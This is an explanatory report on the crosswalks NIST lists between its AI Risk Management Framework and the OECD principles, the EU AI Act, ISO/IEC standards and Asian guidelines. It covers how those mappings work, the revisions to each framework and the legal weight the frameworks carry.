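# Crosswalks between the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO, OECD, EU and other AI frameworks

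## The AI RMF and the crosswalks that NIST lists

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Organisations that follow it often also follow other documents, such as the EU's AI Act, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), or joint standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. A crosswalk is a table that matches parts of one framework to related parts of another. NIST keeps a public list of thirteen crosswalks for the AI RMF.

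Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST wrote it after a request for information, a concept paper, two public drafts and three workshops. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and not specific to any sector or use case.

### How the AI RMF is built

Most of the AI RMF's practical content is in its core, which divides four functions into 19 categories, and those into 72 subcategories. GOVERN covers an organisation's culture, policies and responsibilities, and applies at every stage of its work. MAP covers the context of a particular system, MEASURE covers its testing, and MANAGE covers the treatment of the risks identified. Each subcategory is a short numbered statement of something an organisation should have in place.

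Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at the University of California, Berkeley, counts MAP 1.1, for example, among the most important subcategories. *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Newman, 2023) explains that it calls on organisations to analyse a system's real-world context and to document the "potential positive and negative impacts of system use" on everyone from individuals to society and the planet. Crosswalks can cite MAP 1.1 by number, and subcategories are the smallest units in the core.

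Beside the core stand seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, which the agency explains in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023):

- *Valid and reliable*: the system meets the requirements of its intended use and goes on doing so without failure.
- *Safe*: it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
- *Secure and resilient*: it resists attack, and it withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully.
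- *Accountable and transparent*: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for it.
- *Explainable and interpretable*: people can find out how the system reached a decision and what the output means for them.
- *Privacy-enhanced*: its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data.
- *Fair, with harmful bias managed*: its developers deal with bias from institutions, from data and computation, and from human judgement.

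NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. It also warns that the characteristics can conflict (some privacy techniques reduce accuracy) and that ideas of fairness differ between cultures. The differences over fairness matter for crosswalks because two frameworks can use the word "fair" with different meanings.

NIST borrowed much of this vocabulary. It adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and the standard ISO/IEC 22989, and took its wording for "safe", "accuracy" and "robustness" from another ISO/IEC document. Some matches between the AI RMF and OECD or ISO texts therefore exist because NIST used those texts as sources. These matches are real, but they are weak evidence that two bodies reached the same view independently.

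The AI RMF is voluntary, but a company that sells AI systems in Europe has to follow the AI Act, and a customer may insist on certification against an ISO standard. If work under the AI RMF didn't help with either, a compliance manager would have a decent argument for skipping it. A crosswalk weakens that argument by showing where the same work might also count towards other requirements. When NIST (2023) introduced its crosswalks, it presented the AI RMF as a companion to other guidance and standards, and pointed to its Roadmap, the plan for further work on the framework, which lists alignment with international standards as a top priority.

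### The thirteen documents

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* has twelve rows, one of which holds two documents from Japan. The table below lists the crosswalks by date, with the provider NIST names for each.

| Matched to the AI RMF | Date | Author | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, proposed EU AI Act, Executive Order 13960, Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | 26 January 2023 | NIST | Trustworthiness characteristics |
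| ISO/IEC FDIS 23894, risk management (superseded) | 26 January 2023 | NIST | Clauses |
| BSA Framework to Build Trust in AI | 12 April 2023 | BSA | Risk management practices |
| AI Verify, Singapore | 10 October 2023 | NIST | Test items |
| A Taxonomy of Trustworthiness for AI | 7 December 2023 | UC Berkeley | 150 properties, tied to subcategories |
| ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339 | 11 April 2024 | INCITS | Clauses |
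| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, crosswalk 1 | 29 April 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute | Terms |
| Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, crosswalk 2 | 17 September 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute | Concepts |
| Korea's Guidebook for Development of Trustworthy AI | 23 December 2024 | TTA, Korea | Guidebook items |
| AI Verify, matched to NIST's Generative AI Profile | 28 May 2025 | IMDA, Singapore | Test items |
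| ISO/IEC 23894 (revised crosswalk) | 14 August 2025 | INCITS/AI | Clauses |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 14 August 2025 | INCITS/AI | Clauses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Undated | Microsoft | Clauses |

NIST wrote both crosswalks that appeared with the framework in January 2023. It is listed as a provider only once more, in October 2023. Other bodies wrote the remaining ten. Three of these came from INCITS, the US standards committee for information technology, whose AI group, INCITS/AI, takes part in the ISO/IEC work. Two of the ten map to a standard or framework that NIST had already covered. INCITS/AI redid the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, which NIST had based on the final draft of that standard. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, wrote the second crosswalk to AI Verify, the country's testing framework. That second crosswalk starts from the Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the AI RMF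 that NIST published in July 2024.

Singapore, Japan, Korea and BSA each mapped guidance from their own side. They know that guidance better than NIST staff could, but they also stand to gain if it looks compatible with the American framework. That interest matters when reading a crosswalk table because the matches are matters of judgement.

BSA, a trade association for the software industry, is the clearest case. It published its own Framework to Build Trust in AI in 2021 and supported NIST's work on the AI RMF. BSA (2023) filed the crosswalk on its website as a position paper that "illustrates the alignment" between the two frameworks. *Managing AI Risks*, BSA's blog post about the crosswalk, lists what they have in common, including consultation with diverse stakeholders, defined roles, metrics, checks for bias, feedback after deployment and plans for incidents. It adds that BSA's framework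 has more detail on bias and further recommendations on collecting and examining data. An organisation that had done everything in the AI RMF might therefore still have work to do in those areas under BSA's framework.

The Berkeley taxonomy is hardly a crosswalk in the usual sense, because Newman and her colleagues wrote the document they matched to the AI RMF. NIST names seven characteristics and 72 subcategories but, apart from a few places such as GOVERN 1.2 and MEASURE 2, does not spell out how the two lists relate. Newman and her colleagues broke the characteristics down into 150 properties. They tied each property to the life-cycle stages where it is likely to matter most and to the subcategories that offer guidance on it. A researcher who works on accessibility can look up that property and go straight to the relevant parts of the core. Some properties, such as a person's ability to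 opt out of an AI system, go beyond what NIST made explicit. NIST lists the taxonomy with a date of December 2023, although Newman announced the paper on the day the AI RMF came out.

### What a listing means

NIST lists a crosswalk only if it maps the AI RMF to a resource that is free to use online, reflects the contents of the AI RMF accurately, and does not advertise a product or service. NIST staff review each submission against these conditions before posting it.

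NIST's accuracy condition applies only to how a crosswalk represents the AI RMF, so a crosswalk could misread a clause of the target framework and still qualify for listing. Under NIST's disclaimer, a listing does not mean that NIST endorses the target framework or that either document "comprehensively covers the contents of the other". An organisation that has worked through every row of a crosswalk therefore cannot infer from the listing that it now satisfies the target framework.

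Five of the thirteen documents seem to conflict with NIST's condition about free access, because they map the AI RMF to standards that ISO sells: two to ISO/IEC 23894, one to 42001, one to 42005, and one to the pair 5338 and 5339. The other targets, from the OECD Recommendation to the Korean guidebook, are free to read. NIST's conditions contain no exception for paid standards. The wording of the free-access condition refers to the resource mapped to the AI RMF, so it would be generous to read it as requiring only that the crosswalk be free. Users can download these five crosswalks for free but must pay for the ISO standards to check the ISO side of the mapping.

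### Kinds of mapping

How much a reader has to check depends on what the table records about each pair. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for cybersecurity and privacy documents. The scheme has four main styles and also works well for AI.

A *concept crosswalk* records only that two items are related. A *supportive* mapping records how one item helps achieve another, and can add whether the first is an example of how to achieve the second, an integral part of it, or a prerequisite for it. A *set theory* mapping treats each item as a set of content and records whether item A is a subset of B, a superset of B, equal to B, unrelated to B, or intersects with B, with each having content the other lacks. A *structural* mapping records only parent-child relationships, such as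 that between a category and its subcategories.

In a set theory mapping, the author must also state whether the two items are compared by their wording, their meaning, or the result of putting them into practice. This choice can change how the relationship is classified. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework each have an item on managing identities and credentials, and the texts are almost the same except that one uses "users" and the other "individuals". The items only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning, provided that both words refer to the same people in their own documents.

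The AI RMF crosswalks belong to the first and simplest style. They put an element of the AI RMF next to an element of another document without a typed relation such as "subset" or "equal", which NIST does not require for listing. Scarfone and colleagues think this style suits some jobs, such as pointing readers to further information or mapping with few resources. But they stress that the author should state the intended use, because readers have no other way to know what a match means. They also note that anyone can turn a richer mapping into a bare crosswalk by deleting the relation types. Adding relation types to a bare crosswalk requires an expert to read both texts again.

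This limits how far a reader can use the AI RMF as a hub for combining several crosswalks. If an ISO clause matches a subcategory, and the same subcategory matches a test item in Singapore, the clause also matches the test item when every relation in the chain is "equal" or "subset" and was judged on the same grounds. If the relations are only overlaps, that match does not follow, because the clause may share one half of the subcategory and the test item the other half. A reader cannot tell from a bare crosswalk which case applies.

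Even one person can produce a more informative table than a list of bare pairs. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, matched all 72 subcategories to a set of his own AI controls and marked 47 as met directly and 25 as met in part, with a confidence rating for each. Readers can therefore dispute specific judgments about how well each control fits. He drafted the mapping with AI assistance and reviewed it the next day, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution.

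### The revision

The numbers in these tables refer to a text that NIST is revising. In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called on the agency to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". By June 2026 the framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a notice of the revision, and in August NIST still described the new version as in progress. Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the existing version, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile that will apply the AI RMF to critical infrastructure.

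GOVERN 3 is the category that the instruction is most likely to affect, because it covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that handles AI risk. Only one of its two subcategories, GOVERN 3.1 on diverse teams, directly addresses that subject. The other, GOVERN 3.2, covers roles and responsibilities in human oversight of AI systems. If NIST removed the whole category, it would also remove a natural counterpart to the oversight provisions in other frameworks.

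MEASURE 2.12 is less clear-cut because it covers the assessment of environmental impact and sustainability, a wider subject than climate change. What happens to it depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. The explanation of fairness mentions "equality and equity" and may need new wording. Misinformation has no category of its own in the core. It features more in the Generative AI Profile, which Singapore's 2025 crosswalk refers to.

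Deleting subcategories would leave some rows of the existing crosswalks without a match. Renumbering would be worse, because an old reference could then point to the wrong subcategory without anyone noticing. NIST already has a remedy. Scarfone and colleagues recommend set theory mappings for comparing two versions of the same standard, and a mapping between version 1.0 and its successor would show which rows in the thirteen documents still apply.

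The name may change too. On 29 September 2026 the President signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official documents, according to the National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (NIH, 2026). NIST's topic page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), had its new title by 30 September but still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under the old name. In October, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (NIST, 2026) listed "super intelligence" among the fields of technology risk, next to cybersecurity and privacy. In November NIST (2026) announced a draft "SI Report" on attacks against "Agentic SI Systems". In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion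 among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the switch was incomplete across the government.

The new term is mainly a nuisance for crosswalks. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and a reader in Japan or the EU could easily assume that a NIST document on "SI" is about that. The legal meaning has not changed. NIH reads the order as applying the existing statutory definition of AI to SI, so the term covers ordinary machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The statutory definition differs in one detail from the one in the AI RMF, as it includes the phrase "human-defined objectives" where NIST wrote only "objectives". If the revised framework adopts the statutory wording along with the new name, anyone updating a crosswalk will have to compare the definitions again before comparing the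 rows.

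## How the crosswalk matches terms in the OECD Recommendation and the EU AI Act

Only one crosswalk on NIST's list covers the EU AI Act, and it is a two-page table from January 2023. NIST's *Crosswalk* matches the seven trustworthiness characteristics with terms from four documents: the OECD Recommendation on AI, the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act, Executive Order 13960 on the use of AI by US federal agencies, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Nearly four years later, the table is still marked "Draft for Comment", and NIST still lists the European document as the "Proposed EU AI Act".

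NIST published the table when American and European officials were trying to agree on vocabulary. The joint roadmap of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, or TTC (2022), had just proposed work on interoperable definitions of terms such as "risk", "harm", "bias" and "robustness". Officials hoped that shared terms would later help them write standards and identify responsibilities.

### What the matches rest on

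Three of the seven rows, shortened and partly paraphrased, look like this:

| AI RMF | OECD Recommendation | Proposed EU AI Act | Executive Order 13960 | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe; Safety | Safety | Safe | Safe and effective |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy, on its own and alongside human rights | Privacy-preserving measures | Lawful use that respects national values (with a quotation that mentions privacy law) | Privacy; Data privacy |
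| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Human-centered values and fairness | Non-discrimination | Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values; Responsible | Algorithmic discrimination protections (with phrases on equity, accessibility and safeguards) |

The "safe" row matches terms that share a word and is the soundest of the three, but the word's meaning differs slightly between documents. NIST's definition of safety includes danger to the environment, while the AI Act's definition of a "safety component" mentions only people and property.

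The match between "privacy-enhanced" and "privacy-preserving measures" is stranger, because NIST paired a general property of AI systems with a safeguard for one exceptional kind of data processing. The second phrase now appears in Article 4a of the Act, which lets providers process sensitive personal data when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, provided that they use privacy-preserving measures, limit re-use and delete the data afterwards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added Article 4a, but the 2021 proposal used the phrase in the same way. The table leaves out the General Data Protection Regulation, which contains Europe's general privacy rules.

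The terms differ most in the "fair" row. "Non-discrimination" is a legal concept, and "lawful" is broader still, since an agency can obey every law and still treat people unfairly. Fairness in the AI RMF requires more than balanced results. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly even across demographic groups but which people with disabilities cannot use.

No cell gives an article or paragraph number, so a reader checking a match has to search the target document for the phrase and decide which occurrence NIST meant.

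### The four documents since 2023

The OECD revised its Recommendation in May 2024. The principle that NIST cites as "Human-centered values and fairness" now has a longer heading about the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, "including fairness and privacy". The match probably still holds, but the heading NIST cites is out of date.

The EU proposal became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Council and the European Parliament had changed the proposal considerably, notably by adding a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind used in chatbots.

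President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. When his second administration revoked President Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, it left this order in place. The Blueprint was never binding, and since the change of administration it has remained only in the Biden White House archive.

### Terms and obligations

Two documents can share all their terms while one imposes heavy obligations and the other none, because a term only names a quality. An obligation requires someone to do something for certain systems by a certain time, usually with a consequence for failure.

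Of the four documents in the table, only the AI Act binds private companies. The OECD Recommendation and the Blueprint are not binding, and the executive order addresses federal agencies. Matching terms therefore captures much of the content of the OECD principles but misses most of what a company needs to know about the AI Act.

Between the proposal and the final EU AI Act, legislators added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks to the threats that providers must address under Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also added a paragraph on benchmarks. NIST's table would look the same for either version, because it matches terms, and "accuracy", "robustness" and "cybersecurity" appear in both.

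### Article 15 beside MEASURE 2.5 to 2.7

Most of the duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses including CV-sorting software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. The table below sets the provider's duties, from the European Commission's *Article 15*, beside the nearest subcategories in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023).

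| The provider must | When | Nearest subcategory | Work left to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy and robustness | From design through the whole life cycle | MEASURE 2.5: demonstrate validity and reliability, document limits | Reach a level that the authorities accept as appropriate |
| Declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use | When supplying the system | MEASURE 2.5 | Put the figures in the document that customers receive |
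| Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and control feedback loops if it keeps learning | In design and after release | MEASURE 2.6: evaluate safety, demonstrate that the system can fail safely | Stop biased outputs from returning as inputs |
| Protect the system against attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples | Throughout the life cycle | MEASURE 2.7: evaluate and document security and resilience | Build measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks |

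The gap is clearest for security. An organisation can satisfy MEASURE 2.7 by evaluating its system's security and documenting the result, even if the result is poor, whereas Article 15 requires the provider to address the weaknesses. The AI RMF covers risk treatment in its MANAGE function, so an organisation that used the whole framework would probably have some defences, but NIST does not specify how strong they must be.

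The AI RMF is more demanding in a few places. Unlike Article 15 of the EU AI Act, it calls for documentation of how far results generalise beyond the conditions in which the developers built the system (MEASURE 2.5), and for accuracy measures that take account of how people and the AI system work together.

GOVERN 1.1 of the AI RMF asks organisations to understand, manage and document their legal requirements, which for a provider in Europe include Article 15 of the AI Act. The AI RMF therefore covers Article 15 only in the sense that it asks providers to meet requirements the Act already places on them.

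Test results carry over better. The Act requires technical documentation showing how a system meets the requirements, and a provider can use results from MEASURE 2.5 there if the tests fit the system's intended purpose. This would save a compliance team some testing, but the team would still have to make the legal argument.

### Article 9 and risk tolerance

The AI RMF differs from Article 9 mainly in who decides how much risk is too much. Within any limits set by law, the AI RMF lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its goals. It also leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement. The safety test in MEASURE 2.6 includes a check that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's tolerance.

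Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the risks a provider must manage are those "to health, safety or fundamental rights", including risks from foreseeable misuse, as *Risk Management System*, an engineering guide to the Act, explains. The provider must eliminate or reduce these risks as far as is technically feasible. Before sale, it must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9*.

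Under Article 9, as under the AI RMF, the provider first judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it cannot treat that judgement as final. Suppose a CV-sorting tool rejects qualified applicants over 50 more often than younger ones. A company that used only the AI RMF could record the disparity, find it within its tolerance and, if no law forbade it, carry on. Under Article 9 the disparity is a risk to a fundamental right, and a market surveillance authority can disagree with the company about whether it is acceptable.

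### Presumption of conformity

A provider may use any evidence it has, including tests it ran under the AI RMF, to try to prove compliance. It is in a stronger position if its system conforms to a harmonised standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. Under Article 40, the system is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut the presumption.

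Neither the AI RMF nor a crosswalk can create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and even a document from the European standards bodies does not do so automatically. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write the AI Act standards, are preparing a technical report on how those standards fit together, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* notes that the report will not lead to this presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews each finished standard against the Act and submits it for citation only if it reflects the law accurately.

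The Act has a few other routes to a similar result, all within EU law. The Commission can adopt its own common specifications under Article 41. Since the Omnibus, a system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, also counts under Article 42 as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies announced a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

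So far the EU AI Act has one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced it in July. The Official Journal published the reference to it in October, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which it applies. The other harmonised standards were still in development that month. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several may not arrive before April 2027 and that the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case they are late again.

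EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17, on quality management, as the Estonian standards body EVS notes, and does little for the two articles discussed above. For high-risk systems, the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables* applies the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter. Article 17 is in Section 3, so it is not obvious how far the presumption applies to this standard. Providers do not yet have a cited standard to rely on for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity or risk management.

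The process for developing the standards is also in dispute. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make it more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, set two new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Articles 9 and 15 are among the postponed rules, so no provider has to comply with them yet.

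If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The Omnibus also contains something close to a crosswalk with legal force. Where product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act would (the test is an "equivalent or higher level of protection"), the Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that limit the overlapping duties. It must specify the systems and requirements involved, the conditions for the limit and its extent, and the overall level of protection must not fall. NIST's table has none of these elements, so a company arguing that its AI RMF work is equivalent to an article of the Act would have to supply them all itself.

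### US states that refer to the AI RMF

Some US state legislatures have given the AI RMF legal weight by naming it in legislation. Colorado's AI Act, as signed in 2024, offered a defence to a company that found and cured its own violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. The Act also made the AI RMF one of the standards for judging whether a company's risk management programme was reasonable. Legislators later postponed the law from February to June 2026 amid arguments over rewriting it, so a company should check the text now in force before relying on the defence.

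The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. One of its defences covers a company that discovers a violation through internal review while it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The Act names the profile but not the main AI Risk Management Framework.

California has mostly used the AI RMF for its own purchasing. In 2023, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to base their guidelines for buying and using generative AI on the framework, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States*. In 2024, he vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to consider NIST guidance.

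Under the European presumption, following a cited standard supports the claim that a system meets the law. The Colorado and Texas defences apply when something has gone wrong, and protect a company that was careful and caught the problem itself. Each defence depends on its state's own statute, so it doesn't help the same company under EU law. Because the Texas law refers to the most recent version of the NIST profile, a new version would change what a company there has to follow without a vote by the Texas legislature.

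## How the crosswalks match clauses in ISO/IEC standards

Unlike the table for the EU AI Act, the five crosswalks to ISO/IEC standards give clause numbers, so a reader who has the standard can look up each match. They cover five standards:

- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing the risks of AI and builds on ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management.
- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes with which an organisation runs its work on AI.
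- ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society.
- ISO/IEC 5338 describes the processes that make up an AI system's life cycle.
- ISO/IEC 5339, which IEC (2024) published in January 2024, gives a broad view of AI applications, their context and their stakeholders.

NIST's Roadmap gave six ISO/IEC documents as examples of standards that should have crosswalks. Three of them still have none on the list: 22989 on terminology, 24028 on trustworthiness and 38507 on the governance of AI.

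### Life cycles and trustworthiness terms in 5338 and 5339

INCITS's crosswalk to 5338 and 5339, which NIST hosts, is the least detailed of the five. It mostly sets diagrams side by side to align the stages of the life cycle, the context of an AI system and the people it affects. The last diagram pairs the AI RMF's functions with the three perspectives in 5339. MAP can inform the people who make an application, MEASURE those who use it, and MANAGE those affected by it. These pairings are loose. For example, MEASURE includes much testing before release, which is work for the makers.

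The crosswalk's one table on trustworthiness is more useful. Five of the AI RMF's seven characteristics have a counterpart in 5339, but "safe" and "privacy-enhanced" have none. In the other direction, controllability, predictability and dependability appear in 5339 and have no counterpart among NIST's characteristics. (The table gives controllability and predictability the same clause number, 5.5.2.7, and never mentions 5.5.2.5, so one of the two may be a misprint.)

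ISO addresses safety and NIST addresses control, despite the gaps in the crosswalk. ISO/IEC 42001 lists safety and privacy among the objectives an organisation may set, and it defines safety in nearly the same words as NIST. Under MANAGE 2.4 of the AI RMF, organisations should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that departs from its intended use, which is close to what most people would mean by controllability. The gaps arise because INCITS compared NIST's seven characteristics with the headings of a single clause. That clause takes most of its list from older ISO/IEC documents and treats the terms as properties of an application, while NIST's characteristics also cover the social setting in which people use a system.

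### ISO/IEC 23894 and the four functions

Both versions of the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 assign clauses to the four functions, but not to the categories or subcategories within them. The table below compares NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) with the 2025 INCITS/AI revision, which NIST now lists.

| Function | Examples of clauses in both versions | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
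| GOVERN | Leadership (5.2), integration (5.3), design (5.4) | Evaluation (5.6), general clause on the risk process (6.1) |
| MAP | Scope (6.3.2), context (6.3.3), risk sources (6.4.2.3) | Assets and their value (6.4.2.2) |
| MEASURE | Controls (6.4.2.5), consequences (6.4.3.2), likelihood (6.4.3.3) | Risk evaluation (6.4.4) |
| MANAGE | Implementation (5.5), risk treatment (6.5) | Evaluation (5.6) |

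The most important addition is clause 6.4.4, risk evaluation, in which an organisation compares the risks it has analysed with its criteria for acceptable risk. The 2023 version went straight from analysis to treatment.

The placement of clause 6.4.4 under MEASURE is debatable. In ISO/IEC 42001, evaluating risks includes ranking them for treatment, which the AI RMF puts in MANAGE 1.2. Clause 6.4.4 is therefore also relevant to MANAGE 1.2, although the crosswalk does not list it there.

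Several ISO clauses appear under two AI RMF functions because the frameworks divide the same work differently. ISO treats the analysis of consequences and likelihood as one step. In the AI RMF, MAP 5.1 covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and MEASURE covers the analysis and tracking of risks, so INCITS/AI listed the ISO clauses under both. Clause 6.7, on recording and reporting, appears under MAP, MEASURE and MANAGE. An organisation needs to do this work only once, but it may need to file the same record in several places.

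In 2023 NIST marked eight clauses, including 5.5 on implementation and 6.6 on monitoring, as referring to ISO 31000. In the revision, INCITS/AI replaced these marks with a general note that 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000. This made the crosswalk less useful in one respect, because ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) is meant to be used with ISO 31000, and the marks showed readers where they were most likely to need it.

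A new note in the revision lists one clause, 6.2 on communication and consultation, as having no match in the AI RMF. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the table, which places clause 5.4.5, on establishing communication and consultation, under GOVERN. The AI RMF also has a category, GOVERN 5, on engagement with the people involved in or affected by AI. The note is also incomplete, because the table leaves out clause 4, on the principles of risk management. Clause 4 includes advice to seek dialogue with diverse groups inside and outside the organisation.

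### ISO/IEC 42005 and the 19 categories

The INCITS/AI crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005, also on NIST's site, works one level further down. It has a row for each of the 19 categories. Eleven rows cite clauses of 42005, and eight contain only a dash:

- GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity
- GOVERN 6 and MAP 4, on third-party software and data
- MEASURE 1, on choosing methods and metrics
- MANAGE 1 to 4, the whole of that function

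A dash tells the reader more than a weak match would. A company that has done a thorough impact assessment can see that it needs other evidence for MANAGE, because an impact assessment mainly finds and records effects, while MANAGE is about acting on them. All three categories on third parties (GOVERN 6, MAP 4 and MANAGE 3) have a dash, so a company that builds on another firm's model should not rely on the assessment to cover its suppliers. The dashes also make the other eleven rows more credible, because they show that the crosswalk doesn't force a match for every category.

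Some of the dashes in the table may be too strict. The crosswalk never cites clause 6.9, "Measures to address harms and benefits", which is in the contents list of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) and looks like at least a partial match for MANAGE. It also omits clause 5.3. In that clause, the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), suggests that organisations document the processes they have or plan for treating foreseeable impacts. Clause 5.7, on thresholds and impact scales, might similarly support MEASURE 1. A company could therefore reuse more of its impact assessment than the table indicates, but the assessment would not replace MANAGE, because documenting a planned measure is not the same as carrying it out.

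The ISO column is headed "DIS 42005", the draft's designation, although ISO and IEC had published the final standard three months before the crosswalk came out. The clause numbers match the published standard's table of contents, so the outdated heading matters little.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the 72 subcategories

The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 is the most detailed and probably the most useful, because an organisation can seek certification against this standard. NIST's list gives no date for this Microsoft document, but it was on the programme of a joint INCITS and NIST workshop on 28 September 2023. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *How to put it into practice* (2023) links to the file for that workshop. The agenda (INCITS/NIST, 2023) has Kim Lucy introducing the crosswalk with an example from GOVERN, followed by examples from MAP and MEASURE, but none from MANAGE. ANSI's *INCITS and NIST Joint Workshop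 on Risk Management for AI Systems* (2023) lists Lucy as a Microsoft speaker.

The table cites the final draft of the standard. Voting on that draft opened only on 6 October, according to ISO/IEC (2023), so the table either drew on an advance copy or was updated after the workshop. Every clause number it cites still exists in the published standard.

To read the table, it helps to know which parts of 42001 are compulsory. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an Indian edition with the same text as the ISO original. It has three relevant layers:

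- Clauses 4 to 10 contain requirements that every conforming organisation must meet, from setting an AI policy to running internal audits.
- Annex A lists 38 controls, which are specific measures such as keeping event logs. An organisation can leave some out, but it must justify its choices in a "statement of applicability".
- Annex B has an item for each control, under the same number. It repeats the control with "should" in place of "shall" and adds guidance, which an organisation can depart from without giving a reason.

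The crosswalk cites clauses 4 to 10 and Annex B, but never Annex A. Readers who want to know what a control requires have to change the B in the citation to an A and look it up in Annex A. The next table shows how many subcategories are matched to each part of the standard, using the clause numbers as printed.

| Function | Clauses 4 to 10 only | Both | Annex B only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
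| GOVERN | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| MAP | 2 | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| MEASURE | 2 | 8 | 12 | 22 |
| MANAGE | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 12 | 26 | 34 | 72 |

Almost half of the subcategories therefore depend entirely on controls that a conforming organisation may have left out. The share is highest in MEASURE, which covers the testing of AI systems.

Every subcategory has at least one match, but the table doesn't show how strong each one is, so strong matches look the same as much weaker ones. One strong match pairs GOVERN 2.3, which makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, with the clauses on leadership and management review, which put duties directly on top management.

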